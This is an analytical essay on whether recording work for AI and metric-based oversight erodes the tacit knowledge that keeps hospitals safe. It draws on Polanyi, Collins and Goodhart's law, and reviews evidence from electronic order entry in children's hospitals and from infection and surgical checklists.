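# Does instrumenting organizations for AI oversight erase the tacit knowledge that kept them safe?

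## What tacit knowledge is, and how recording work could make it less safe

Tacit knowledge is what skilled people use in their work but have not, or cannot fully, put in writing. Hospitals, railways and software companies depend on it for safety. They also increasingly record their staff's work in logs, checklists and metrics that software can monitor, and AI now does part of the monitoring. Some researchers worry that recording work this way drives out the judgment that used to prevent accidents. Others think that unrecorded judgment was never very dependable, and that an organization without records has little chance of correcting it.

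In an invented example, a nurse on a night shift passes the bed of a man recovering from surgery. His pulse, temperature and blood pressure are normal, but she tells the doctor on call that "he doesn't look right", and the doctor comes to see him. Later, the hospital replaces such remarks with a field in the electronic record. The nurse now picks "none", "mild" or "marked" from a drop-down menu called "nurse concern", and a reason from a second menu (breathing, color, behavior or other). The hospital can now search and count nurses' concerns, but it may also have lost useful information, depending on what the nurse knew.

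### Polanyi's idea and Collins's three kinds

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966, reissued 2009), he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was that people can pick out a familiar face among a million others but usually cannot explain how.

Polanyi (1962) explained why in an earlier essay, *Tacit Knowing*. He described a cyclist who relies on many small muscular movements while attending to the ride as a whole. He called the awareness of the movements subsidiary and the awareness of the ride focal, and he held that nobody can be aware of the same thing in both ways at once. A cyclist who concentrates on the separate movements can no longer attend to the ride as a whole. Similarly, the nurse attends to the man in the bed while relying on his color, his posture and the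 way he answers her, and any one of these may mean little to her when she isolates it. Polanyi also wrote that a textbook list of symptoms is useless to medical students until they have learned to apply it at the bedside.

His slogan leaves open whether people cannot put such knowledge into words or just have not done so yet. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins dealt with this by separating three kinds of tacit knowledge.

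Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Collins wrote in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that it stays unwritten "for no deep reason". Either someone is keeping a secret, or they don't realize what the other person needs to be told. Suppose the man in the bed joked with everyone yesterday and is silent today. The nurse could easily write that down, but it may not occur to her that the doctor doesn't know.

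Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge held in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle. It includes the nurse's ability to see when skin is slightly gray and to feel when it is too clammy.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by living or working in that group. The rules of a language are the standard example. On the ward, it includes a shared sense of what justifies waking a doctor at four in the morning and how seriously to take those words from this particular nurse. Collins stresses that the three kinds usually occur together and feel alike to someone trying to learn them, so a single remark may draw on all three.

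### What a record can capture

Relational knowledge is the easiest to record, though only a bit at a time and only if someone knows what to ask. That can be hard, as Collins learned in the 1970s when he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. American laboratories had already built it, and written instructions existed. Yet no scientist built one from written sources alone, and everyone who succeeded had talked to someone who already had. The length of one electrical lead mattered, for example, but early builders had kept it short because they were copying a working design without knowing why it worked. The philosopher Tim Thornton, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, doubts that this counts as knowledge, since nobody seems to have known about the lead. Whether or not it counts as knowledge, a habit can protect people even though no one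 in the organization can explain it, and interviews with the staff would then not reveal it.

According to Collins, somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but in a special sense. Polanyi gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle, which says that the radius of the turn should be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. No human rides by calculating this, though a fast enough robot might. Thornton objects that such a formula describes the task but leaves the rider's own knowledge as tacit as before. By the same reasoning, a sensor may detect poor circulation as well as the nurse does, and may make the hospital safer, but its readings will not teach the next nurse to recognize the signs she saw.

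Collective knowledge is the hardest kind to record. Collins says that nobody can make it explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he leaves room for a future discovery. In his example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and still be acceptable depends on what the community expects of bread.

AI has moved this boundary somewhat. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) recalls that the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s ran on rules that programmers got by interviewing experts, and that they failed wherever competent people knowingly bend a rule. Collins thought that language models come much closer to learning the way people absorb a culture, although they lack the early upbringing in which children acquire moral understanding. Such models can also learn from recordings of people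 at work, which may contain skills that the workers could never have described. The form of the record matters a good deal, because a drop-down menu with three options holds far less than a recording of the nurse's conversation with the doctor.

### Instrumenting, work as done and proxy measures

Instrumenting means changing work so that it leaves records a machine can read, such as form fields, sensor readings and metrics. It is already common. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) cites a 2024 OECD survey in which about 90% of US firms said they monitor their workers in some way. About 72% said they monitor the speed of work, and 55% the content of communications.

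"AI oversight" can mean that AI watches an organization, for instance by scanning the ward's charts for patients nobody has checked, or that people watch an AI system, for instance by reviewing whether its alerts about patients were right. Here it has the first meaning unless the text says that people are doing the watching. Both often need the same records. A hospital that wants to audit its alert software has to know what the nurses saw and when, so it has a reason to install the drop-down menu even if it doesn't want to monitor the nurses.

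Records describe work imperfectly. Safety researchers use "work as done" to mean how people actually carry out a job, as opposed to how procedures and records describe it. For example, if the computer is at the far end of the corridor, a nurse may check her patients through the night and fill in all the fields at six in the morning. This is a workaround, an unofficial way of getting the job done when the system does not fit it. Her entries are then a compliance record, which shows that she completed a required step but little about how well or when she did it. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that describing work is not the same as knowing how to do it.

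Safety is hard to measure because success consists largely of things that did not happen. Organizations therefore use proxy measures, numbers that stand in for safety. The hospital might track the share of patients for whom nurses have completed the concern field. Such measures are subject to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which dealt with audits of British universities.

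*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a proxy can diverge from its goal, and all four could happen on the ward.

- **Regressional.** The measure M equals the goal G plus random noise, so the highest values of M contain more than their share of luck. If half of the variation between wards is noise and both parts follow a normal distribution, a ward that scores 10 points above average is on average only 5 points better. No choice of imperfect measure avoids this.
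- **Extremal.** The relationship held in the ordinary range and fails outside it. A rise in completion from 60% to 80% may reflect more attention to patients, while the last few points before 100% come from nurses who click "none" by reflex.
- **Causal.** Managers act on the number directly. They make the field mandatory before a nurse can close the chart, and completion jumps while attention to patients stays where it was.
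- **Adversarial.** People with goals of their own respond to the measure. This is close to Campbell's law, which holds that the more decisions depend on a social indicator, the more people will corrupt it.

Manheim and Garrabrant add that the damage depends on how much effort goes into optimizing the proxy. Software that checks every chart every hour applies more pressure than a manager who reads twenty charts a month.

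### Five ways a record could lower safety

The simplest way recording could make work less safe is by leaving out what mattered. A doctor who reads "Marked concern, behavior" does not learn that a talkative man has gone quiet. Yuan (2026), in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, argues that experts pick up weak signals of trouble that are often missing from task logs and performance indicators. The paper sets out a vision and offers no data, but Polanyi's view that any breakdown of a skill into parts is incomplete gives some reason to expect the problem. An omission does the most harm when readers assume the record is complete. Strathern (2000), in *The Tyranny of Transparency*, described audit as a practice in which "one kind of reality is knowingly eclipsed".

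Records can also give organizations a reason to remove experienced staff. After two years of concern scores, a manager may conclude that the database now holds the nurses' knowledge and that the ward needs fewer experienced nurses. Cullen and colleagues describe how firms can take records once kept for oversight and use them to train AI that does the work itself. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organizations tend to discover the value of human judgment after they have made it scarce, because AI performs adequately in routine conditions and its shortcomings show only when something goes wrong.

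One proposal tries to put a number on this danger. *When Not to Automate* (2026) scores the tacit knowledge that an organization would lose by automating a role:

TKE = 0.4 × (1 − κ) + 0.3 × IR + 0.3 × CM

Here TKE stands for tacit knowledge erosion, κ for how far people can codify the role's knowledge, IR for how irreversible the loss would be, and CM for how critical the role is. A senior role with five years of experience, where errors have serious consequences, scores about 0.56. The weak point is κ, because a manager who believes that the drop-down menu holds what the nurse knows will set it at 0.8 where an experienced nurse might say 0.2, which lowers the score by 0.24. The formula is therefore least reliable when managers overestimate how much of the knowledge can be codified, which is the situation it is meant to guard against.

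The third danger arises even if the record is complete. A spoken remark starts a conversation, in which the doctor can ask what has changed since yesterday and a junior nurse at the desk can listen. If the menu replaces the remark, that conversation is lost. Collins's laser builders needed such informal contact because neither side knew in advance which details the other was missing, and a form covers only the questions its designers thought of.

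People may also change what they record once they know who will use it. Some will aim to score well on the metric, as Goodhart's law predicts. Others will stop speaking frankly, like the nurse who picks "mild" because "marked" would require an explanation if the patient turned out to be fine. There is experimental evidence that people hold back, though not from hospitals. In a later version of their study, summarized in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, Cullen and colleagues showed videos about AI to 971 workers recruited online. Half saw a version explaining that companies can train AI on records of workers' behavior, including their answers to this survey. In that group, 41% refused to share their past survey data for a $10 bonus, compared with 25% of the others.

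Song and colleagues had 61 professionals complete simulated tasks, such as handling an employee's private complaint, and then asked whether others in the organization could reuse what they had written. Of the 30 who were told that AI systems would reuse it, 23 agreed, compared with 30 of the 31 who were told that human professionals would. The sample is small, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Participants in both experiments were deciding whether to hand over expertise, and worries about being replaced affected their decisions. A nurse who fears blame for a wrong call has a different motive, so the results make it plausible that nurses would stay silent on the ward but don't show that they do.

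Finally, a skill can lapse while the skilled person stays in the job. Suppose software fills in the concern field from the patient's vital signs and the nurse merely confirms it. She gets less practice in looking at the patient, and new nurses may never learn how. This is deskilling, the decline of a skill because people no longer practice it. Researchers have looked for it among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI.

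### The case for writing it down

Informal knowledge has serious weaknesses. The nurse's remark lasts only as long as the doctor remembers it, and it may be lost at the change of shift. Song and colleagues note that when experienced employees leave, an organization can lose the judgment needed to recognize exceptions. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip design, argues that knowledge kept in individual engineers' heads is hard to pass on and hard to protect, and that AI cannot use it at all, which implies that tacit knowledge is erased by the failure to record it.

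Informal knowledge can be wrong, too. Polanyi remarked that a swimmer may have a mistaken idea of how he stays afloat. He floats anyway and knows it at once, but a nurse can't check a hunch that quickly. Colleagues remember the night she was right and forget the false alarms. With a record, the hospital can count how often "marked concern" came before a real deterioration and how often patients deteriorated after staff entered "none". It might find that staff worry too little about a certain group of patients, which no one would notice from memory.

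Records also help people learn. Polanyi granted that studying the movements in a skill is useful in training, and that taking a recognized pattern apart can deepen a person's understanding if they then put it back together. Cullen and colleagues, though concerned about workers' bargaining power, describe customer service software that learns from the best agents and spreads their methods to less skilled ones. And if much of what people call tacit knowledge is relational in Collins's sense, it could in principle be written down.

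Both sides can be right about different wards. If a menu prompts a phone call, the doctor and nurse still talk, and the menu leaves some record of the conversation. If it replaces the call, the doctor saves time but misses whatever the nurse could not fit into the menu. Yuan proposes a compromise in which an organization captures part of what experts sense and the experts check the interpretation over time.

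### Three questions for each case

The evidence on these arguments comes from nine cases: electronic ordering in three children's hospitals, checklists in intensive care and surgery, nurses' worry and hospital warning scores, colonoscopy with AI, digital messages in place of railway dispatchers' shared radio, automated track inspection on American railroads, safety reporting and driver monitoring on European railways, AI and metrics in software operations, and Amazon's outages of 2025 and 2026. The quality of the evidence varies widely, and it is easy to blame lost tacit knowledge after any accident. Three questions help test that explanation.

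**Did outcomes worsen against a fair comparison?** A fair comparison needs similar wards without the menu, or at least a long enough record from before the change to show the trend. Otherwise, a rise in deaths after the menu arrived could be due to the hospital admitting sicker patients from the same month. The outcome measured should be harm to patients, since completion rates and response times are only proxies for it.

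**Was knowledge lost?** The nurses may notice as much as ever but have stopped reporting it, which would call for a different remedy than lost knowledge. Signs of loss would be that nurses are now worse at spotting deterioration when the software is off, or that the people who could spot it have left and their successors cannot.

**Did that loss cause the harm?** New systems tend to arrive with bad software, extra workload and staff cuts, any of which can hurt patients even if no one loses any knowledge. If the menu takes four minutes to load and the doctor hears about the patient four minutes late, the software is at fault, and a faster computer would fix it.

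## Electronic ordering in three children's hospitals

With computerized physician order entry, doctors type their orders for drugs and tests into a computer instead of writing them on paper or telling a nurse. Every order then leaves a record that software can check, for instance against the patient's allergies. Hospitals had good reason to want this, because prescribing is a common source of error and the US Institute of Medicine estimated in 1999 that medical errors contributed to between 44,000 and 98,000 American deaths a year. In October 2002, Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh installed a system made by Cerner. According to The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006), the hospital wanted to be one of the first US children's hospitals to place every order electronically.

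### Admitting a critically ill child

The Pittsburgh hospital's transport team brought in more than 1,000 patients a year from other hospitals, many of them babies who needed intensive care. Under the old routine, doctors and nurses ordered drugs and tests while the child was on the way, according to a BusinessWeek article quoted in HC Renewal's *UPMC as "Proving Ground" for IT Tests On Children* (2009). Once the child arrived, writing an order took seconds, Joseph Carcillo, a critical care doctor at the hospital, said in an interview for *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006). A nurse at the bedside could then go to a dispensing machine and make up the drug right away.

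In *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, a letter to *Pediatrics*, Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) listed changes that came with the new system. Nobody could place an order until the child was physically present and registered. The hospital moved drug dispensing from a satellite pharmacy to a central one, and doctors were further from nurses while entering orders.

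Carcillo described the software's problems in emergencies. Its designers had built it for general wards, and entering orders for a child arriving in intensive care might take 10 to 20 clicks. The computers sometimes froze. The system also locked a child's record while a pharmacist was using it, so if the child got worse after the first drug, the doctor could not always order another.

### The deaths in Pittsburgh

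Carcillo and his colleagues had expected the system to save lives. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) looked back at 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals during the 13 months before electronic ordering began and the 5 months after. The death rate rose from 2.80% (39 of 1,394 children) to 6.57% (36 of 548).

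At the old rate, about 15 of those 548 children would have died (548 × 39/1,394 = 15.3), so there were roughly 21 more deaths than expected. Transfers barely changed, from about 107 a month to about 110, while deaths rose from 3 a month to about 7.

The study also reported an odds ratio, which compares the odds of death (deaths divided by survivors) before and after the change. The odds were 39/1,355 before and 36/512 after, or about 2.4 times as high. When Han and colleagues adjusted for other factors linked to mortality, the ratio rose to 3.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.94 to 5.55, so chance is a poor explanation for the increase. The measured differences between the children don't explain it either, since adjusting for them made the ratio larger.

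Something the study did not measure could still explain part of the result. The study had no comparison hospital, so it cannot separate the software's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time. The five months of follow-up fell mostly in winter, when children get more respiratory infections, whereas the earlier period covered a whole year. G. Daniel Martich, the chief medical information officer of the medical center that runs the hospital, told BusinessWeek that the study was flawed and that centralizing the pharmacy had also disrupted care. That is a fair objection to blaming the software alone, but a weaker defense of the project, because the hospital introduced the new rules and the software together and the children were exposed to both.

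Another complication is that the whole hospital switched over in six days. Morgan (2007), in *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?*, was surprised that clinicians had trained three months before the switch. Carr and First (2014), in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, raised the possibility that the short follow-up had coincided with a period of adjustment. If so, the study provides little evidence about the system's long-run effect, though the early deaths would still matter.

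Others at the hospital rejected the finding altogether. Dr. Eugene Wiener said he did not believe "a single patient died because of this", as Fierce Healthcare's *SPOTLIGHT* reported, and pointed out that medication errors had fallen every year since the change. An earlier study from the same hospital had also found fewer adverse drug events (injuries caused by drugs). But these figures are compatible with a rise in deaths, because the right drug at the right dose can arrive too late, and a count of wrong drugs and doses would miss that. Medication errors are a proxy measure, and in Pittsburgh they may have fallen while the children who most needed fast treatment did worse.

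### Seattle and Stanford

A year after Pittsburgh, Seattle Children's Hospital introduced similar software in its pediatric intensive care unit. *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006) compared the 13 months before with the 13 months after, covering 2,533 patients. Mortality fell from 4.22% to 3.46%, and the ratio of actual deaths to the number predicted from the children's condition fell from 0.98 to 0.77. Neither drop was statistically significant.

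The closest match to the Pittsburgh study is the group of children transferred from other hospitals, and Seattle had only 284 of them. Their mortality fell from 9.6% (12 of 125) to 6.29% (10 of 159). I roughly calculate an odds ratio of 0.6 from those counts, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 1.5. The study could therefore have missed a moderate rise in deaths, but a tripling like Pittsburgh's is unlikely.

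Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford switched to electronic ordering in November 2007. Longhurst and colleagues (2010) compared about 17,000 hospital stays after the change with 80,000 from the nearly seven years before it. Adjusted mortality fell by 20%, which they estimated at 36 fewer deaths over 18 months. The long earlier record protects against the effect of an unusual year better than Pittsburgh's 13 months. However, the confidence interval ran from 0.8% to 40%, so the true effect could be close to zero, and Stanford Medicine (2010) acknowledged that other efforts to improve care may have contributed. The study also covered the whole hospital, where most children are much less ill than those arriving by transport in Pittsburgh, so an overall benefit could hide some harm to a few patients.

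The hospitals prepared very differently. Seattle's team learned about Pittsburgh's problems before going live. Del Beccaro and colleagues used standardized order sets, which are bundles of orders that a doctor can select together instead of entering each one separately. They kept a way to get drugs outside the system in an emergency and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. These measures address most of Carcillo's complaints.

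Stanford modified its commercial software locally. Stanford Children's Health's *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality Associated With Physician Order Entry System* describes screens that could show doctors relevant blood test results and practice guidelines as they ordered a drug. Longhurst credited supportive staff and a strong commitment to the implementation. He also told Merrill, in *Study correlates CPOE with decreased mortality rates*, that the time from order to administration for urgent drugs had improved by 20%. If delay harmed children in Pittsburgh, one would expect this kind of difference at a hospital where deaths fell.

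Staffing is harder to compare, because the hospitals explained how people worked but gave little information about how many there were. Pittsburgh changed staff roles to suit the system. At a discussion of the two earlier studies hosted by MEDITECH, a competing software vendor, participants noted that a nurse in Pittsburgh had to activate each order before the pharmacy could approve it, which took nurses away from the bedside. A vendor has an interest in blaming the implementation rather than the product, but the independent experts mostly agreed. Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, called the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies "almost non-comparable" and argued that results often depend more on the organization than on the technology.

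That seems right, so Seattle's result does not invalidate Pittsburgh's, though it is evidence against the idea that electronic ordering is in itself dangerous for critically ill children.

### The errors that order entry creates

Even a careful rollout leaves some problems in the software. For *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005) surveyed 261 junior doctors at a 750-bed teaching hospital, interviewed staff and followed them at work. They found 22 ways the hospital's ordering system made medication errors more likely.

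Some errors came from screens that showed the tablet size the pharmacy stocked, which some doctors mistook for the normal dose. If the usual dose of a drug was 20 or 30 milligrams but the pharmacy stocked 10-milligram tablets, the screen showed 10. In the survey, 73% said they had used the display in the previous three months to work out a low dose of a drug they rarely prescribed.

Other problems came from splitting the work between systems. Doctors had to renew antibiotics after three days, and the reminder was a sticker on the paper chart. They now ordered from the electronic chart, which showed no reminder, and 83% had seen a gap in a patient's treatment as a result. Ordering a new dose and canceling the old one were separate steps, so a patient could end up on both. A doctor might have to open 20 screens to see everything one patient was taking.

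The recorded times were not always accurate. Nurses were supposed to log each drug as they gave it, which meant stopping, finding a free terminal and looking up the patient. They told the researchers that they logged up to 60% of drugs after giving them. Anyone who used those timestamps to check for late doses, by hand or with AI, would partly be measuring when nurses got to a computer.

Koppel and colleagues counted risks that staff reported, not injuries, and did not compare them with the risks of paper orders. Critics quoted by American Medical News (2005) objected that the software dated from the late 1960s and that the hospital had since replaced it. But newer systems have the problem too. *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors in pediatrics* (2024) cites a review of 14 studies in which technology caused a median of 26% of prescribing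 errors in hospitals with order entry, and notes that such errors can persist for more than ten years.

The best evidence on how these risks change over time comes from an Australian children's hospital that introduced its system in stages. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, randomized the order in which eight groups of wards switched, to compare electronic with paper ordering over the same months. They reviewed 35,260 medication orders. In the first 70 days the overall error rate hardly changed, but errors that could have caused significant harm rose by 62%. A year later those errors had returned to their old level, and the overall error rate was 36% lower than before the switch. Duplicate prescriptions, however, were still 48% more common than on paper, which fits Koppel's account of doctors ordering a new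 dose without canceling the old one.

This pattern makes Pittsburgh's bad first months more believable and suggests that such periods can be temporary. But Westbrook's team found few cases of actual harm, and no clear increase in them during the first 70 days. The trial therefore supports the idea that the transition can be dangerous, but it doesn't show that the transition causes deaths.

Reviews of the wider research are more favorable to order entry, but they have the same gap in evidence on injuries to patients. Ong, Wahab and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of enhanced computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support system*, found 12 studies in children, 10 of which reported significantly fewer medication errors. In the pooled results, the odds of an error were about three times higher before the systems were introduced. The results varied greatly between studies,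 most of which assessed potential harm, so Ong and colleagues concluded that robust evidence on injuries is lacking.

*Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients in hospital and primary healthcare settings* (2024) analyzed 42 studies of electronic records, a broader category than electronic ordering. Of these, 18 pointed toward higher mortality, but the increase was statistically significant in only two, one of which was the Pittsburgh study. The Pittsburgh result is therefore an outlier, though most hospitals did not install their systems in six days or forbid orders before the patient arrived.

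### Lost knowledge or a blocked routine

In Pittsburgh, the answer to the first of the three questions for testing each case is a qualified yes, because deaths rose sharply but the comparison was weak. The answer to the second, whether anyone lost knowledge, looks more like no. Carcillo complained that doctors and nurses knew what to do but the system kept them from doing it in time, not that doctors had forgotten how to treat a failing child or that nurses could no longer prepare drugs. Five months is also a short time for experienced staff to lose a skill.

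The system's designers may not have known something the bedside staff knew. Ordering before arrival was easy to describe, which makes it relational knowledge in Collins's sense, and a designer who had followed one transfer from the first phone call could have seen why it mattered. Either nobody told the designers or they did not grasp how much depended on the minutes before a patient arrived. Seattle's remedy was to write down more of this knowledge as order sets and a rule for emergencies.

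The loss of tacit knowledge is a more plausible explanation for the deaths where doctors and nurses stopped working side by side. A nurse who hears a doctor thinking aloud can prepare the next drug before anyone orders it, but she gets no such warning when the order arrives on a screen. The Seattle hospital considered these conversations worth protecting. But none of the studies separates the effect of losing them from the effects of the extra clicks, the distant pharmacy or the ban on early orders, so we don't know how many of the deaths, if any, it caused.

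Later events in Pittsburgh also point to a blocked routine. Martich said in 2009 that the hospital had fixed its "workflow issues" and that technology had since helped to lower mortality. He was defending his own institution, and HC Renewal reasonably asked for studies showing this. But if he was right, the staff had kept their skills, because changing the workflow alone would not have restored lost expertise.

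## Checklists in intensive care and surgery

Pittsburgh's ordering system got in the way of staff who knew what to do. Using a checklist requires much less of them, since it only lists steps they should already be taking and records that they took them. Checklists are therefore a better test of whether writing work down harms safety in itself, because frozen computers or a distant pharmacy can't be the cause of the harm.

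### Michigan's intensive care units

Many intensive care patients need a central venous catheter, a narrow tube that runs into a large vein and ends close to the heart. Doctors use it to give drugs and fluids, but it can also let bacteria straight into the blood. These infections may have killed as many as 28,000 intensive care patients a year in the United States, according to Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*. Their study followed a program in Michigan that asked staff to do five things, all of which federal guidelines already recommended:

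- wash their hands
- use full-barrier precautions, such as a sterile gown, gloves and a large drape over the patient
- clean the skin with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic
- avoid the vein in the groin if possible
- remove catheters that patients no longer need

The program included more than a list of these steps. Hospitals put all the supplies for inserting a catheter on one cart, doctors and nurses discussed every day which catheters could come out, and each unit regularly received its own infection figures. Staff were supposed to stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in emergencies.

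Of the 108 units that joined, 103 supplied data for the analysis. Their average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day) to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, but the units were too small for this to show that half of them had eliminated the problem. A typical unit had about 500 catheter-days in three months, so at a rate of 1.4 per 1,000 it would average 0.7 infections, and about half of such units would report none by chance. Pronovost's adjusted estimate of a 66% reduction (95% confidence interval 50% to 77%) is a better summary.

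The study had no control group, and 48 of the units supplied no figures from before the program, mostly because they started it right away. However, the result held in the 53 units with continuous data, and the infection-control staff who counted infections were not on the teams trying to reduce them. More important for this report, Pronovost and colleagues could not afford to have anyone watch the insertions, so they showed that infections fell in units that had a checklist, but not how often anyone followed it.

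### Nurses, peers and trusted data

Although newspapers credited the simple checklist, Pronovost himself wrote in a 2009 article with the sociologist Charles Bosk and two others that a checklist can achieve "not much" on its own, as Nichols reports in *Reality Check for Checklists*.

*Explaining Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Bosk and colleagues, 2011) gave a fuller explanation, starting with the nurses. A nurse with the authority to stop the procedure watched each insertion and noted whether the doctor followed the list. This broke the usual etiquette that nurses do not correct doctors. Nurses said they did not want their heads bitten off, and doctors worried about looking stupid in front of colleagues. The program's leaders told nurses to phone them if a doctor insisted on going ahead improperly, and encouraged senior doctors to invite challenges. No nurse phoned, but some said that threatening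 to do so had worked very well. A few doctors phoned to complain that the program was stirring up a revolution among the nurses.

Units also put pressure on one another. Their teams met every six months at workshops of up to 500 people, where they traded advice on difficult colleagues. Each hospital could compare its infection rate with anonymous figures from the others, and many units posted their results on staff bulletin boards. The program withheld the rates from the public to keep the teams' trust, but its leaders contacted a hospital's chief executive when a unit failed to send data.

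All this is plausible but untested. Two of the five authors had led the program, and nobody did fieldwork while it was running. Another possible explanation is that hospitals bought a better antiseptic, chlorhexidine, which once stocked protects patients whether or not a nurse dares to speak up. At the start, 19% of hospitals included it in their catheter kits. Six weeks after the program wrote to chief executives about it, 64% stocked it on their catheter carts.

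On either explanation, the checklist did not replace anyone's judgment. Doctors still needed manual skill to find the vein, which is somatic knowledge in Collins's sense, and nobody tried to put that skill on the list. Nurses could already see when a doctor broke sterile technique, and the program gave them a way to act on what they saw.

### England's attempt to match Michigan

Later research suggests that Michigan's gains were real. Deaths in hospital fell more at the participating hospitals than at others in the region, though deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. In a randomized trial elsewhere, hospitals using the program improved faster than the general trend. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) cites both results, along with a less encouraging one.

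From 2009 to 2011, a British government agency ran a version of the program, called Matching Michigan, in more than 200 English intensive care units. The units joined in four groups, so researchers could compare those in the program with those still waiting. The first group of adult units started with 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, and by the end the rate across all adult units was 1.48, almost the same as Michigan's. But each new group started at about the level the earlier groups had reached. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the program did not target, fell just as fast.

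The program may still have helped. The waiting units were not a true control group, because they had heard about the program and the health department had been promoting the same steps since 2007. Some of the decline may also reflect how often staff tested for infections. Doctors confirm these infections with blood tests, so a unit that tests less will find fewer of them. In 17 English units, the number of tests ranged from about 5 to 40 per 100 patient-days. England later set up a standardized national surveillance system. Before that, detection, diagnosis and reporting varied substantially, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*.

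Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of them in the program. They judged that the program had transformed one unit, that five had strengthened what they already did, and that 11 had changed little. Many staff saw the program as one more order from the government. Teams from different units did not meet again after the training sessions. At one hospital, executives sent emails asking for missing data, and a senior nurse said staff went back to ticking boxes and lost interest in how doctors inserted catheters.

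The observers also heard about informal habits not worth preserving. A junior doctor described inserting catheters with only gloves for protection, because the senior doctor on duty did it that way and made life miserable for anyone who didn't. Knowing what each senior doctor expects is part of a ward's unwritten knowledge. Here that knowledge put patients at risk, and a written rule backed by a confident nurse would have made them safer.

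The English program copied Michigan's components but not the relationships that may have made them work. Its designers could not have learned about those relationships from Michigan's original protocol, which did not mention the social hours at the workshops, the calls to chief executives or the offer to take nurses' calls. Michigan's leaders had improvised these and recognized the importance of some only in later discussions with sociologists. If tacit knowledge was lost in this case, it was knowledge of how to run the program, and better records would have helped to preserve it.

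### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, including confirming the patient's identity and the site of the surgery, which the team goes through aloud at set points before and after an operation. Haynes and colleagues (2009) tested it in eight hospitals around the world and found that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. Patient Safety Solutions points out in *What's New in the Patient Safety World* that the teams achieved this without completing every item. People therefore disagreed over whether the list itself or a change in culture had caused the improvement.

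Ontario provided a much larger test when it began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared outcomes at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after the change, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither decrease was statistically significant.

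The checklist may still have prevented some deaths. The confidence interval includes a reduction of up to a fifth in the odds of death, and the observed difference, if real, would amount to about 64 fewer deaths in three months (0.06% of 106,370 operations). But the interval excludes anything close to the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues reported. The good health of Ontario's patients does not by itself explain the result, because emergency patients, who were at much higher risk, also had no significant fall in deaths (from 4.51% to 4.12%).

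Urbach and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The hospitals in the first study knew that researchers were watching, and people often work more carefully when watched. Hospitals that improve are also more likely to publish their results. Most of the other studies that found large benefits combined the checklist with extensive team training. Ontario did not require such training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals had an educational program or made some other special effort.

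A few outcomes in Ontario got worse. The odds of a complication after day surgery more than doubled, recorded cases of deep vein thrombosis (a clot, usually in the leg) rose from 0.03% to 0.07%, and ventilator use rose from 0.08% to 0.12%. Complications increased significantly at three hospitals, though they fell significantly at six. This is weak evidence of harm, because the overall complication rate hardly changed, fewer patients needed an unplanned second operation, and a study that examines this many outcomes will usually find a few that get worse. The checklist may also have prompted staff to look for clots they used to miss. Urbach and colleagues did not test anyone's skills, but deaths and complications did not rise overall, as they should have if surgeons had lost enough judgment to matter.

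### What a completed checklist proves

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% from then on. A coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, typically decided whether a team had completed it. Because the figures were public, hospitals had a reason to aim for high ones, as Goodhart's law would predict. Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, wrote an editorial on the study by Urbach and colleagues, and The Hospitalist covered the editorial under the heading *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. The study also cites a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory.

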